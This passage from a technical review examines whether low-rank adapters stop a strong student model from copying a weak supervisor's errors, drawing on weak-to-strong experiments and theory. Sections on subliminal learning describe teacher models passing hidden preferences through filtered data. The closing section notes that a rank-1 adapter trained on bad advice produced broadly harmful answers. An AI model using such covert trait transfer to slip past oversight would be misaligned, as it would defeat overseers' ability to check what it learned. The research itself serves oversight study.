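Larger students shared fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite their greater capacity. This counts against the idea that limited capacity protects a student from copying errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data, and they cite earlier studies in which networks with ample capacity failed to match another network's predictions. Larger students may also get more answers right and be more confident in them.

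This is compatible with the finding that students overfit most when they are much larger than their supervisors, because overfitting here means a drop from the student's own peak performance. A large student can drop several points from a high peak and still repeat fewer errors than a small student that never performed much better than its supervisor.

### A confidence loss reduced copying

There was a way to get some of the lost performance back. Burns and colleagues added a second term to the training loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own current answer even where the weak label contradicts it:

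loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own verdict)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the target a low probability. The student's own verdict is its current prediction rounded to yes or no, with the cut-off set so that half of each batch counts as yes. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

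With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly by making the student repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's agreement with the supervisor fell below the student's accuracy, which by the formula above means that the student shared fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. The loss also reduced overfitting. For large gaps between supervisor and student, it cut the advantage of stopping training by true labels instead of weak labels from 15 points to about 5.

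The confidence loss acts as a kind of constraint on the student's answers but leaves the weights free to change. It also adds the information that half the answers should be yes, which an adapter doesn't have. For small students it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### LoRA gave no improvement at any rank

Burns and colleagues tried using LoRA to regularise the student, restricting its training so that it would fit the weak labels less closely. They found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, even when they varied the rank.

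It is hard to know how much to trust this result. The researchers list LoRA among the methods they tried in preliminary experiments, and warn that they did not tune each method optimally and that better tuning might change the outcome. They don't give the ranks, learning rates, tasks or model sizes. "No improvement" could mean that the adapters matched full fine-tuning or did worse. Since adapters usually need a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, an untuned comparison could easily have made them look better or worse than they are.

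The choice of models could also have hidden a benefit of LoRA. For their methods in general, Burns and colleagues tuned settings only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets, and kept the full GPT-4 model for the final tests. If they tried LoRA during tuning, they tried it on smaller models, where overfitting is mild and LoRA had little to prevent. The confidence loss would also have looked unpromising on small students. In their main language experiments, they used agreement with held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training. If they did the same in the LoRA runs, LoRA had even less overfitting left to prevent.

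LoRA was one of several ways of restraining the weights that failed in the same setting. Stronger weight decay and dropout brought no significant improvement, and neither did averaging the weights over the course of training. Another method, meant to protect what the model learned in pretraining, first trained only an output layer on the frozen model and then fine-tuned everything, but it brought no significant improvement either. These other failures make it less likely that a single badly chosen learning rate explains the LoRA result.

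The researchers also tried adding random noise to the weak labels. Students then matched the original weak labels less well, especially early in training, but did not match the true labels any better. Most weak labels are correct, so a student that follows them less closely will lose some correct guidance along with the errors. An adapter that only made the student imitate the labels less closely would have the same problem.

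Two explanations for the null result seem more plausible than bad luck. Yes-or-no labels may contain so little information that even a rank-1 adapter can store them all, in which case changing the rank would make no difference. Alternatively, Burns and colleagues point out that their students were already bad at imitating the weak labels, and that regularisation could matter more where imitation is easy. For example, students quickly learned the artificial errors that depended on prompt length. The researchers also expect future models to represent human behaviour well, having read so much about it, which would make a human supervisor's errors easier to imitate than a small model's.

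If the second explanation is right, adapters could still work in a different setting, but mistakes that are easy to imitate may be just as easy to learn through a low-rank update.

### EleutherAI's replication used adapters throughout

EleutherAI's 2024 replication used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Both models, and the ceiling model, were trained with rank-8 adapters. Training lasted at most three epochs, and EleutherAI stopped the student's training early based on how well it predicted held-out weak labels. The models were scored by ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example.

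PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to close, so a student with an adapter can outperform its supervisor on a wide range of tasks. The adapter may not have contributed to this, since Burns and colleagues got positive PGR in almost every setting without relying on adapters.

Suppose the supervisor scores 70 on some test, the student with the adapter 80 and the ceiling model 90. If EleutherAI had also fully fine-tuned the same student on the same labels, a score of 76 would mean the adapter helped, 80 that it made no difference, and 84 that it did harm. The published PGR would be 0.5 in all three cases. Adding more datasets doesn't solve this, because the fully fine-tuned student's score is missing for each of them.

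EleutherAI then tried to improve on the basic method. It twice had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. It also tried several loss functions, including a confidence loss. Finally, it trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activations and used their predictions to relabel examples or to drop the 10% that looked most doubtful. None of these changes helped consistently. The confidence loss came closest, beating the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the difference could be due to chance.

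EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It estimated where its two models would fall on the GPT-4 family's scale, assuming that compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The student has 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor, which on this assumption means about 256 times the compute. Burns and colleagues had seen little effect from the confidence loss for gaps of that size, so there is no need to suppose that the rank-8 adapter had already prevented the copying that the other methods were supposed to prevent. A larger gap would be a better test of whether an adapter helps.

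### Later studies change the labels and keep the adapter

The replication's design has since served for other questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, followed it for 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, 180 training runs in all. They wanted to know whether a student gains more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes. Their measure of similarity is

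κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies of 70% and 80% on yes-or-no questions, it is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. If the two models actually agree on 84% of questions, κ is about 0.58. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so a near miss counts differently from a confident disagreement.

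Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. Goel and colleagues think this is due to complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor correctly answers some questions the student would have got wrong, and the student learns from those answers. If they are right, part of the benefit of weak-to-strong training comes from the student learning answers that differ from its own, and an adapter that kept the student close to its original answers would reduce that benefit.

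*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) provides the clearest figures on how much wrong labels harm a student that learns through an adapter. A small supervisor model labelled multiple-choice questions on science and everyday situations. The students were larger models from the same family, trained with LoRA. One group trained on a random selection of the supervisor's labels, a second on the same number of labels that a filter had picked as trustworthy, and a third on true labels. The filter is a small network that predicts from the supervisor's internal state whether the supervisor's answer is correct. It was trained on a different set of questions with known answers.

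The supervisor for the OLMo2 students averaged 43.1% on the tests, and the one for the Qwen3 students 52.6%. The students' averages, in percent, were:

| Student | No training | Weak labels, random selection | Weak labels, filtered | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

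With a low-rank adapter, training on true labels improved OLMo2-13B by 7.4 points over no training, but training on unfiltered weak labels improved it by only 0.9. The adapter didn't prevent the model from learning the supervisor's wrong answers along with the correct ones. When a filter removed most of the wrong answers before training, the model did almost as well as it did with true labels.

However, the same student did not get worse, although its supervisor was wrong on more than half of the test questions and presumably did about as badly on the training set. When a model chooses among several options and its errors are scattered, the right answer can still be its most common choice, which may be enough to keep the student from getting worse. The Qwen3 students lost only 1.0 to 1.4 points to wrong labels. All the students in these columns used adapters, so the difference between the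 two families must come from something else, such as the supervisors' accuracy or the kind of errors they make.

These results also show that a high PGR can mostly reflect what the student could do before training. With unfiltered labels, OLMo2-13B has a PGR of (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1), or 0.83, but with no training at all its PGR would be 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring from the untrained student instead of from the supervisor. On that scale, the student recovered only 12% of the gain that true labels would have given it. A comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning should also include the untrained student. Otherwise, an adapter that had barely changed the model could be mistaken for one that had resisted the supervisor's errors.

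Preference training is meant to avoid a weak model's errors by not training the student to imitate its answers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, gave the same questions to a weak model and an even weaker one, such as Qwen3 models with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained Qwen3-8B through an adapter to prefer the better model's answers. The student learns from the difference between two answers, so a mistake that both contain should have little influence. Merging the adapters from several such pairs of models raised Qwen3-8B's average by 6.8 points on reasoning tests and 7.3 on questions that require searching for information.

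On the search questions, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B simply to imitate the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, which left it worse than with no training. If that run used an adapter, as the main experiments did, the adapter did not prevent the harm from imitating a weaker model. In a similar failure during their preliminary runs, one common form of preference training reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%. The researchers fixed this by switching to a training objective that also rewards the preferred answer directly.

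Anthropic's work on automated research also used adapters. In one of Wen and colleagues' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, the student first makes one ordinary pass over a selection of weakly labelled examples. The method then tries small random changes to the adapter's B matrices and moves in the directions that make the student more confident and more consistent. A consistent student prefers the same one of two chatbot answers when their order is swapped. This second stage uses no labels, so the student can't learn any of the supervisor's errors from it. Searching by random changes is easier with few parameters, which is probably why the agents searched over an adapter.

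The method that achieved that PGR also chooses its examples with the help of a classifier trained on the student's activations, and it combines 16 separately trained students to produce its final answer. Wen and colleagues don't report results at other ranks or with full fine-tuning, so that PGR can't be attributed to the low rank. Their other leading methods mostly work on the labels, by correcting them, weighting them or discarding the doubtful ones, much as the trust filter does.

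A search of weak-to-strong papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that compares low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on the same student and weak labels, and none that varies the adapter rank. Such a paper may exist, since the field publishes quickly, but the two sentences from 2023 are the only direct evidence found so far.

### Two related experiments ran the comparison

Some experiments outside weak-to-strong training have used both adapters and full fine-tuning to train a model on its own outputs or another model's. Adapters did better in an early one. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) describes training T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, without labels to give the same answer to a question however the prompt words it. A model can easily satisfy this objective by giving the same answer to every question.

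Full fine-tuning made the model worse on every dataset and caused it to collapse on almost all of them. On three sets of questions with three possible answers each, its accuracy was 33.3% to 33.5%, no better than guessing. LoRA collapsed less often, generally scored higher and sometimes beat the untrained model. A rule for choosing when to stop training, which also needed no labels, was very effective at preventing collapse too. The adapter therefore sometimes kept the model from fully following a bad training signal, but not reliably, and careful stopping gave much of the same protection. The result is four years old and comes from a task where the bad solution is extreme, whereas a student that copies a supervisor's mistakes usually remains quite good at its task.

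The newer experiment was designed much more carefully, and its results suggest the opposite. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied how a teacher model passes on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed the teacher to love cats, had it continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discarded any reply containing anything but numbers. They then trained a student from the same base model on the remaining lists, without the cat instruction, and asked it to name its favourite animal.

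After training on 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student. Transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256, and the same happened with three other animals. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning, so this comparison, unlike many described so far, doesn't depend on a learning rate that suited only one method.

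Other forms of regularisation had the same effect. A rank-256 adapter trained on 10,000 lists barely picked up the preference, but with a penalty that keeps its weights small, it picked up the preference at least as strongly as a rank-8 adapter without the penalty. Training on more lists also increased the transfer, but repeating a small set for more epochs did not have the same effect. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. In a second setting, the teacher answered ordinary instructions, and a filter removed every answer that hinted at its preference. Adapters of every rank again picked up more of the preference than full fine-tuning did.

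The researchers suspect that regularisation pushes the student towards simple solutions. Full fine-tuning can make the number lists a little more likely in many ways, most of which don't change the model's attitude to cats. With a rank-1 adapter, training has to find one change to each matrix that works for all the lists. The instruction to love cats had influenced every list, so a change that imitates that instruction is a good candidate.

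This experiment differs from weak-to-strong training in some important ways. Its teacher and student shared a base model, whereas a weak supervisor is normally a different, smaller model, and the effect is much weaker between different base models. The number lists also had no correct answers, whereas a strong student's existing knowledge often contradicts a wrong weak label. For each rank, the researchers reported the learning rate that produced the strongest preference while the student's writing stayed coherent. That is a fair way to measure how much each method can transmit, but someone who chose the learning rate for good task performance might see less transmission.

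Regularisation does not always make matters worse. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which a KL penalty towards the original model kept harmful behaviour confined to the subject it was trained on. But their own results show that a smaller update does not always transmit less of a teacher's influence. If a supervisor's mistakes have one simple cause that affects many labels, a low-rank adapter might learn that cause sooner than full fine-tuning would.

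## When does theory predict that a restricted student will beat its supervisor?

A student that learns only from a supervisor's labels can still beat the supervisor if it can represent the truth but cannot reproduce the supervisor's errors. Several theorems make this precise for simple models, but none shows that low-rank adapters have this property. Rank limits how many directions an update can use, but a supervisor's errors may need fewer directions than the truth does.

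### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answers are numbers. They measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their answers. The student has a fixed set of functions it can learn, and training picks the one closest to the supervisor. They prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

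The misfit is the distance between the trained student and the supervisor, so researchers can measure it without true labels. The theorem requires the set of possible students to contain the true function and to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear functions, for example, form a convex set.

Suppose there are only two questions, so that a point on a plane can represent a model's answers. The true answers are 3 and 0, or (3, 0). The student can give any answer to the first question but always answers 0 to the second, which confines it to the horizontal axis. If the supervisor's answers are (2, 2), its squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. The closest the student can get to them is (2, 0). Its misfit is 4 and its error is 1, exactly the supervisor's error minus the misfit. (The example adds up the squared differences instead of averaging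 them, which doesn't affect the theorem.)

Now suppose the supervisor answers (1, 0), which has an error of 4. The restriction doesn't exclude this mistake, so the student can copy the answer perfectly. The misfit is then 0, and the student gains nothing.

The last two rows of the table show what happens when the restriction excludes the truth.

| Truth | Weak labels | Supervisor's error | Student | Misfit | Student's error |
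|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (2, 2) | 5 | (2, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (3, 2) | (2, 2) | 1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 5 |

The misfit is 4 in three of the rows, but the student does better than its supervisor in one, equally well in another and much worse in the last. A large misfit indicates improvement only if the student can represent the truth. The restriction therefore has to prevent the student from reproducing the supervisor's errors while still allowing it to represent the truth.

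The proof uses the triangle formed by the supervisor, the trained student and the truth. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor. Convexity guarantees that this move is possible, so the student would not have been the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

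Charikar and colleagues also cover the case where the student can only get close to the truth. If its best possible error is ε, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to √ε, plus terms that shrink as the number of weak labels grows. Because of the square root, even a small ε can weaken the guarantee noticeably. With errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 could weaken it by roughly 0.1.

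In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, the gain was close to the misfit on synthetic data and roughly followed it on real data. In one set of tests, the student was a transformer pretrained on molecules, the supervisors were much smaller transformers, and only a final linear layer was trained on each. For the widest supervisor, on a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90, and the student's actual error was 1.07. On a dataset about solubility in water, the difference was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's error was 1.39. The misfit clearly overstated the gain there, and Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the correction terms are not negligible. When they swapped the two models in a synthetic test, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the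 student lost.

### Low-rank adapters don't meet the theorem's conditions

Matrices of rank r or less don't form a convex set. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank 1, but their average has rank 2.

A small example shows that this can reverse the theorem's conclusion. Suppose a student must learn a 2 by 2 update to a linear model, and the inputs vary equally in every direction, so the error is the sum of the squared differences between matrix entries. The correct update is diagonal with entries 3 and 0, so it has rank 1 and a rank-1 adapter can represent it. The supervisor's labels correspond to a diagonal update with entries 2 and e, where e is a mistake in a direction that the correct update leaves unchanged.

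The closest rank-1 matrix to the supervisor's keeps the larger diagonal entry and drops the other. If e is 1.5, the student drops the mistake, and its error is 1 compared with the supervisor's 3.25. If e is 2.5, the student keeps the mistake and drops the useful part, so its error is 15.25, more than twice the supervisor's 7.25. This happens even though the student could represent the truth exactly and the misfit is 4. If the set were convex, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 7.25 − 4 = 3.25.

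In this example the adapter learns the strongest patterns in the labels, whether or not they are correct. A low rank should therefore help most when the supervisor's errors are spread thinly over many directions. It could do harm when one consistent error is stronger than some part of the task, because the student may then learn the error instead of that part.

Freezing A at its random starting values and training only B makes the set of possible updates convex. However, the theorem needs a convex set of functions, and a language model's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights, so averaging the weights of two models doesn't generally average their answers. The theorem would apply approximately in the near-linear setting that Jang and colleagues assumed, but the truth would still have to be reachable through the directions set by A's starting values.

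*Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves a different guarantee for adapters with random factors. It bounds the gap between their loss on N training examples and their loss on new ones. The bound grows roughly as √(r/N), where r is the rank, so cutting the rank from 64 to 16 would halve it. In weak-to-strong training, however, the supervisor would label the new examples too. A small gap would mean that the student predicts the supervisor's labels about as well on new questions as on training questions, which could be true even if it had learned the supervisor's systematic errors.

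The restriction is on weights, so the functions it excludes also depend on the base model. If the base model already represents a supervisor's habit, a tiny update may be enough to make the student show it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a teacher's hidden preferences passed to students about as strongly at rank 8 as at rank 256.

Later work has relaxed the theorem's conditions, but not in a way that covers a single adapter. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. When the set of students isn't convex, a similar guarantee holds for a combination of k students' predictions, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows. Developers could presumably average the predictions of many adapters, but that is a different method from training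 one.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) does not assume convexity. Its bound has an additional term that convexity would keep at or below zero. Here the term may be positive, in which case it could cancel the gain.

Charikar and colleagues also tested a few non-convex sets, which they made by applying one of three common nonlinear functions to the output of a linear layer. The gain still closely matched the misfit. This is encouraging, but changing the last step of a small synthetic model departs much less from the theorem's assumptions than training adapters throughout a language model does.

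### Mistakes the student can't fit without making others

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a result for classification that doesn't need convexity. It requires that the student can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making further errors.

Suppose a supervisor mislabels a film review but correctly labels most paraphrases of it. A student that gives the review and its paraphrases the same label can't copy the mistake without also mislabeling the paraphrases. It will match more of the supervisor's labels if it labels the review and all its paraphrases correctly.

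The theorem measures this with a number c, called the expansion. For any large enough group of correctly labelled examples that the student also gets right, the fraction of mislabelled examples with a neighbour in the group must be more than c times the fraction of correctly labelled examples that the group contains. Neighbours could be paraphrases. If c is 1 and the group contains 90% of the correctly labelled examples, more than 90% of the mislabelled ones must have a neighbour in it.

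For one class of examples, on which the supervisor's error rate is α, the bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement with supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2) + instability

The instability term grows with the share of examples whose neighbours don't all get the same label from the student. The bound applies only if instability and disagreement are both small enough. When c is 0, the student's error can be as large as its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's own error rate. When c is above 2/3, the middle term becomes negative and the student starts to correct the supervisor's mistakes.

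Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The table covers only reviews that the rule labelled, and the student's figures are the worst of five runs.

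| True class | Expansion | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with rule | Error bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, and did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The bound was below the rule's error for negative reviews and above it for positive ones, consistent with these results. But this is a single experiment with two classes, and expansion was only measured approximately.

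Lang and colleagues also describe a student that would learn nothing beyond the rule. It gives each word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative one on "horrible" and zero on everything else reproduce the rule exactly, so two nonzero weights are enough to copy every mistake. The SentenceBERT classifier had hundreds of weights but could not fit the rule exactly because of the way it represented text.

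The theorem doesn't show that a small adapter protects the student simply by being small. It assumes that the student treats similar examples alike, which low rank doesn't ensure. The guarantee also depends on the kind of mistake the supervisor makes. If a supervisor rejects every long answer, and paraphrases of long answers are usually long too, then most neighbours of a wrongly rejected answer are also wrongly rejected. Expansion would be close to zero, and the student could copy the rule without contradicting many of the correct labels.

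### Sharing fewer features with the supervisor

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study a source of error that a student can reduce by averaging. A supervisor trained on a limited number of noisy labels learns some of the noise, and would have made different mistakes with different noise. This part of its error is variance. The rest is bias, which comes from what the model can't represent, whatever the noise.

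Their models are linear, and each uses a limited number of feature directions, which Dong and colleagues call its intrinsic dimension. With s directions for the student and w for the supervisor, of which o overlap, the variances are

supervisor's variance = σ² / (n − w − 1) × w

student's variance = σ² / (n − w − 1) × [o + (s/N)(w − o)]

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the true labels, n is how many of them the supervisor trained on, and N is the number of weak labels. The factor in front is the same for both models and measures how much noise the supervisor picked up in each of its directions. (The formulas are exact for features with a Gaussian distribution.)

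The first term in the brackets, o, is the noise in the directions that both models use. The student inherits all of it, however many weak labels it is trained on. The second term is the noise in the w − o directions that only the supervisor uses. This noise acts like random label noise in the student's training, and averaging reduces it to a fraction s/N.

In one example, a supervisor has 200 directions and a student has 100, with an overlap of 50, and the student learns from 1,000 weak labels. Restricting the student to half its directions can have very different effects, depending on which ones remain.

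| Student | Directions | Overlap | Student's variance as a share of supervisor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 100 | 50 | 32.5% |
| Keeps only shared directions | 50 | 50 | 28.75% |
| Keeps only unshared directions | 50 | 0 | 5% |

Removing the shared directions eliminates most of the inherited noise, while removing the unshared ones hardly helps. Both restricted students have the same number of directions, so the size of the restriction can't explain the difference. The calculation assumes that the remaining directions can represent the truth. If they can't, the student's bias rises.

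A low-rank adapter doesn't select directions according to whether the supervisor shares them, and it may not even reduce the number of useful directions. If training changes the weights only slightly, the student can use at most as many directions as it has trainable parameters, which is about 3 million for a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B. Training on 10,000 examples can reveal at most 10,000 directions, far fewer than the adapter allows. Dong and colleagues also cite experiments in which fine-tuning needed surprisingly few dimensions, and fewer in stronger models, so full fine-tuning may already benefit from a low intrinsic dimension.

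To test the theory on real data, Dong and colleagues trained models to estimate people's ages from photographs. They paired one student with five supervisors and trained only a linear layer on each model. PGR tended to be higher when the student shared a smaller fraction of the supervisor's directions. It also rose when they added noise to the training labels, as expected if the student's advantage comes from averaging noise away.

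The theory gives less reason to expect the student to win when the supervisor's mistakes are systematic. If the supervisor's features can't represent the truth, retraining it on fresh labels won't remove the error, and more weak labels won't let the student average it away. In a synthetic test where noise no longer dominated, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

### Making up for a supervisor's lack of regularisation

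*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows how restricting the size of the student's weights can help. The supervisor and student both use ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalising large weights. The supervisor trains on noisy true labels, and the student trains on the supervisor's answers to new questions.

The best penalty for the supervisor is σ²d/n, where d is the number of inputs and n the number of true labels. If the supervisor's penalty is at least that large, the student can't beat it. If it is smaller, the supervisor has fitted too much noise, and the student can remove some of that noise with a penalty of its own. When the student has more weak labels than inputs, any penalty up to some limit will help. When it has fewer, the penalty may also need to exceed some minimum, and in some cases no penalty works.

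Suppose a supervisor with 500 inputs is trained without a penalty on 2,000 true labels with a noise variance of 1, and its student has unlimited weak labels. Suppose also that the true weights have a total squared size of 1. The supervisor's error is then about 0.33. A student with penalty λ learns the supervisor's weights divided by 1 + λ, which shrinks the true weights along with the noise. Its error is lowest, at 0.25, when λ is 1/3. At λ = 1 the error is back to 0.33, and stronger penalties make the student worse than its supervisor. A supervisor trained with the best penalty would have had an error of about 0.24, and its student could not have improved on that.

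An adapter limits the rank of the changes to the student but not their size, so the ridge result doesn't tell us what rank to use. It does show that a restriction can be too strong or too weak, and that whether it helps at all depends on how well the supervisor was trained. Burns and colleagues found no significant benefit from stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights much as ridge does, so a lack of regularisation may not have been the main problem with their supervisors.

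Moniri and Hassani then weaken the student's penalty in one direction, which could represent something learned in pretraining. The student's advantage grows with the square of the correlation between this direction and the truth. The student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty, but only if the correlation is high enough. An adapter would need a similar bias towards the truth. Its A matrix starts out random, so any such bias has to come from the base model, and full fine-tuning starts from the same base model.

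A third result, for small neural networks, is closer to what people hope an anchor will do. The task combines an easy skill with a hard one that the student already learned in pretraining. Moniri and Hassani's example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, which needs both vocabulary and reasoning. After one training step, the student has begun to learn the easy skill from the supervisor and still has the hard one, which the supervisor never learned. They warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard skill. In this model, short training protects the hard skill, and the student trains its whole first layer with no limit on rank.

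### Scarce labels and early stopping can restrict a student too

Other theory suggests that a student may not need an adapter to filter out its supervisor's noise. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies students trained to convergence without explicit regularisation. When student and supervisor are linear models of the same kind, the student beats its supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels it doesn't learn the task, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise.

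The theory also covers a student with more features than its supervisor. In that case, the scarcer of features and labels can filter out the supervisor's errors, and increasing the other only reduces the student's own estimation noise. If trainable parameters play the role of features, weak labels would usually be scarcer even at rank 1, so lowering the rank would do little to filter errors. The comparison is loose because an adapter's parameters aren't the random features that the theory uses.

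Stopping training early can have a similar effect. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses a linear student that learns the strongest directions in the data as well as its supervisor does, but learns little in the weak ones. In one construction, the supervisor's noise in the weak directions contributes 0.5 to its own error and 2δ² to the student's, where δ measures how much the student has learned in those directions. If the student stops at δ = 0.1, the noise contributes only 0.02 to its error. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that a wider student's error can shrink as fast as the square of its supervisor's. The improvement can be smaller or disappear, depending on when training stops.

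These theorems all show that a restricted student can remove noise. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that, in its class of models, a student can always improve on a supervisor whose error is mostly variance. But a supervisor's consistent preference for short answers is bias rather than variance. In the simplest of these models, a restricted student learns the strongest directions best, and a consistent preference could easily be among them.

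### What rank is enough to copy the supervisor completely?

One could hope to choose a rank too low for the student to imitate its supervisor. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, give a rank at which this hope fails. They consider fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. An adapted network can exactly reproduce any smaller target network if

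rank ≥ width × (target's depth / adapted network's depth)

The proof uses several layers of the large network to imitate each layer of the small one. With eight layers per target layer, the adapters can together produce a change with eight times the rank of any one adapter. The proof also allows the bias vectors to be trained, and it makes a mild assumption about the weight matrices that random matrices almost always satisfy.

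If the target is narrower than the adapted network, the target's width replaces the network's width in the formula. Suppose the student has 32 layers of width 4,096 and the target is a supervisor with 4 layers of width 256. The student has eight layers for each of the supervisor's, so a rank of 256/8 = 32 is enough. At that rank, some setting of the adapters makes the student give the supervisor's answer to every input, including the wrong answers. This isn't very surprising, since the adapters have 8.4 million parameters and the supervisor's weight matrices have only 262,144.

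Zeng and Lee's guarantee is much weaker for transformers. It covers a target of the same size and requires a rank of half the model's width, or 2,048 for a width of 4,096. Their analysis also leaves out skip connections, which real transformers use to carry information past each layer.

In the example, the theorem guarantees that rank 32 is enough to copy any supervisor of that size, but a lower rank, even rank 1, might be enough to copy a particular one. The rank needed depends on how the supervisor differs from the base model. For linear networks, Zeng and Lee show that it is the rank of that difference divided by the number of layers. If the difference has rank 8, rank-1 adapters on eight layers are enough, however wide the models are.

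A student can also copy its supervisor's yes-or-no mistakes without matching the supervisor's exact outputs, and it only has to copy them on the kinds of questions people ask. In one of Zeng and Lee's tests, with networks of width 16, a rank-1 adapter sorted examples into two classes about as accurately as higher-rank adapters.

Zeng and Lee's experiments on a real language model also show that a useful rank can be far below the rank their theory guarantees is enough. RoBERTa-base has a width of 768, so the transformer theorem could require a rank of up to 384. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the pretrained model scored 86.1% with rank-2 adapters and 87.0% with rank-6 adapters. A model that started from random weights scored 52.3% and 54.4% at the same ranks. Pretraining made far more difference than rank because it had already brought the model close to what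 the task required.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the adapter it describes. In tests with small networks, ordinary training had a lower error than Zeng and Lee's construction at low ranks, but at higher ranks its error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁴, while the construction's reached 10⁻⁸. A student might therefore fail to copy its supervisor at a rank that allows a perfect copy, or copy it well enough to repeat its mistakes at a far lower rank. We can't tell from Steele's degrees-of-freedom bound which will happen.

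## Can a small adapter learn systematic errors?

A low-rank adapter can easily learn systematic errors, even at rank 1. A rule such as "reject long answers" takes the same few bits to encode whether it causes 30 wrong labels or 3,000, so a capacity limit that stops a student from memorising random errors may not stop it from learning the rule. In one experiment that mixed the two kinds of error, the student reproduced the supervisor's own errors but not the random ones. In another, training a single rank-1 adapter on bad financial advice made a 14-billion-parameter model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

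### A rule takes few bits however many labels it spoils

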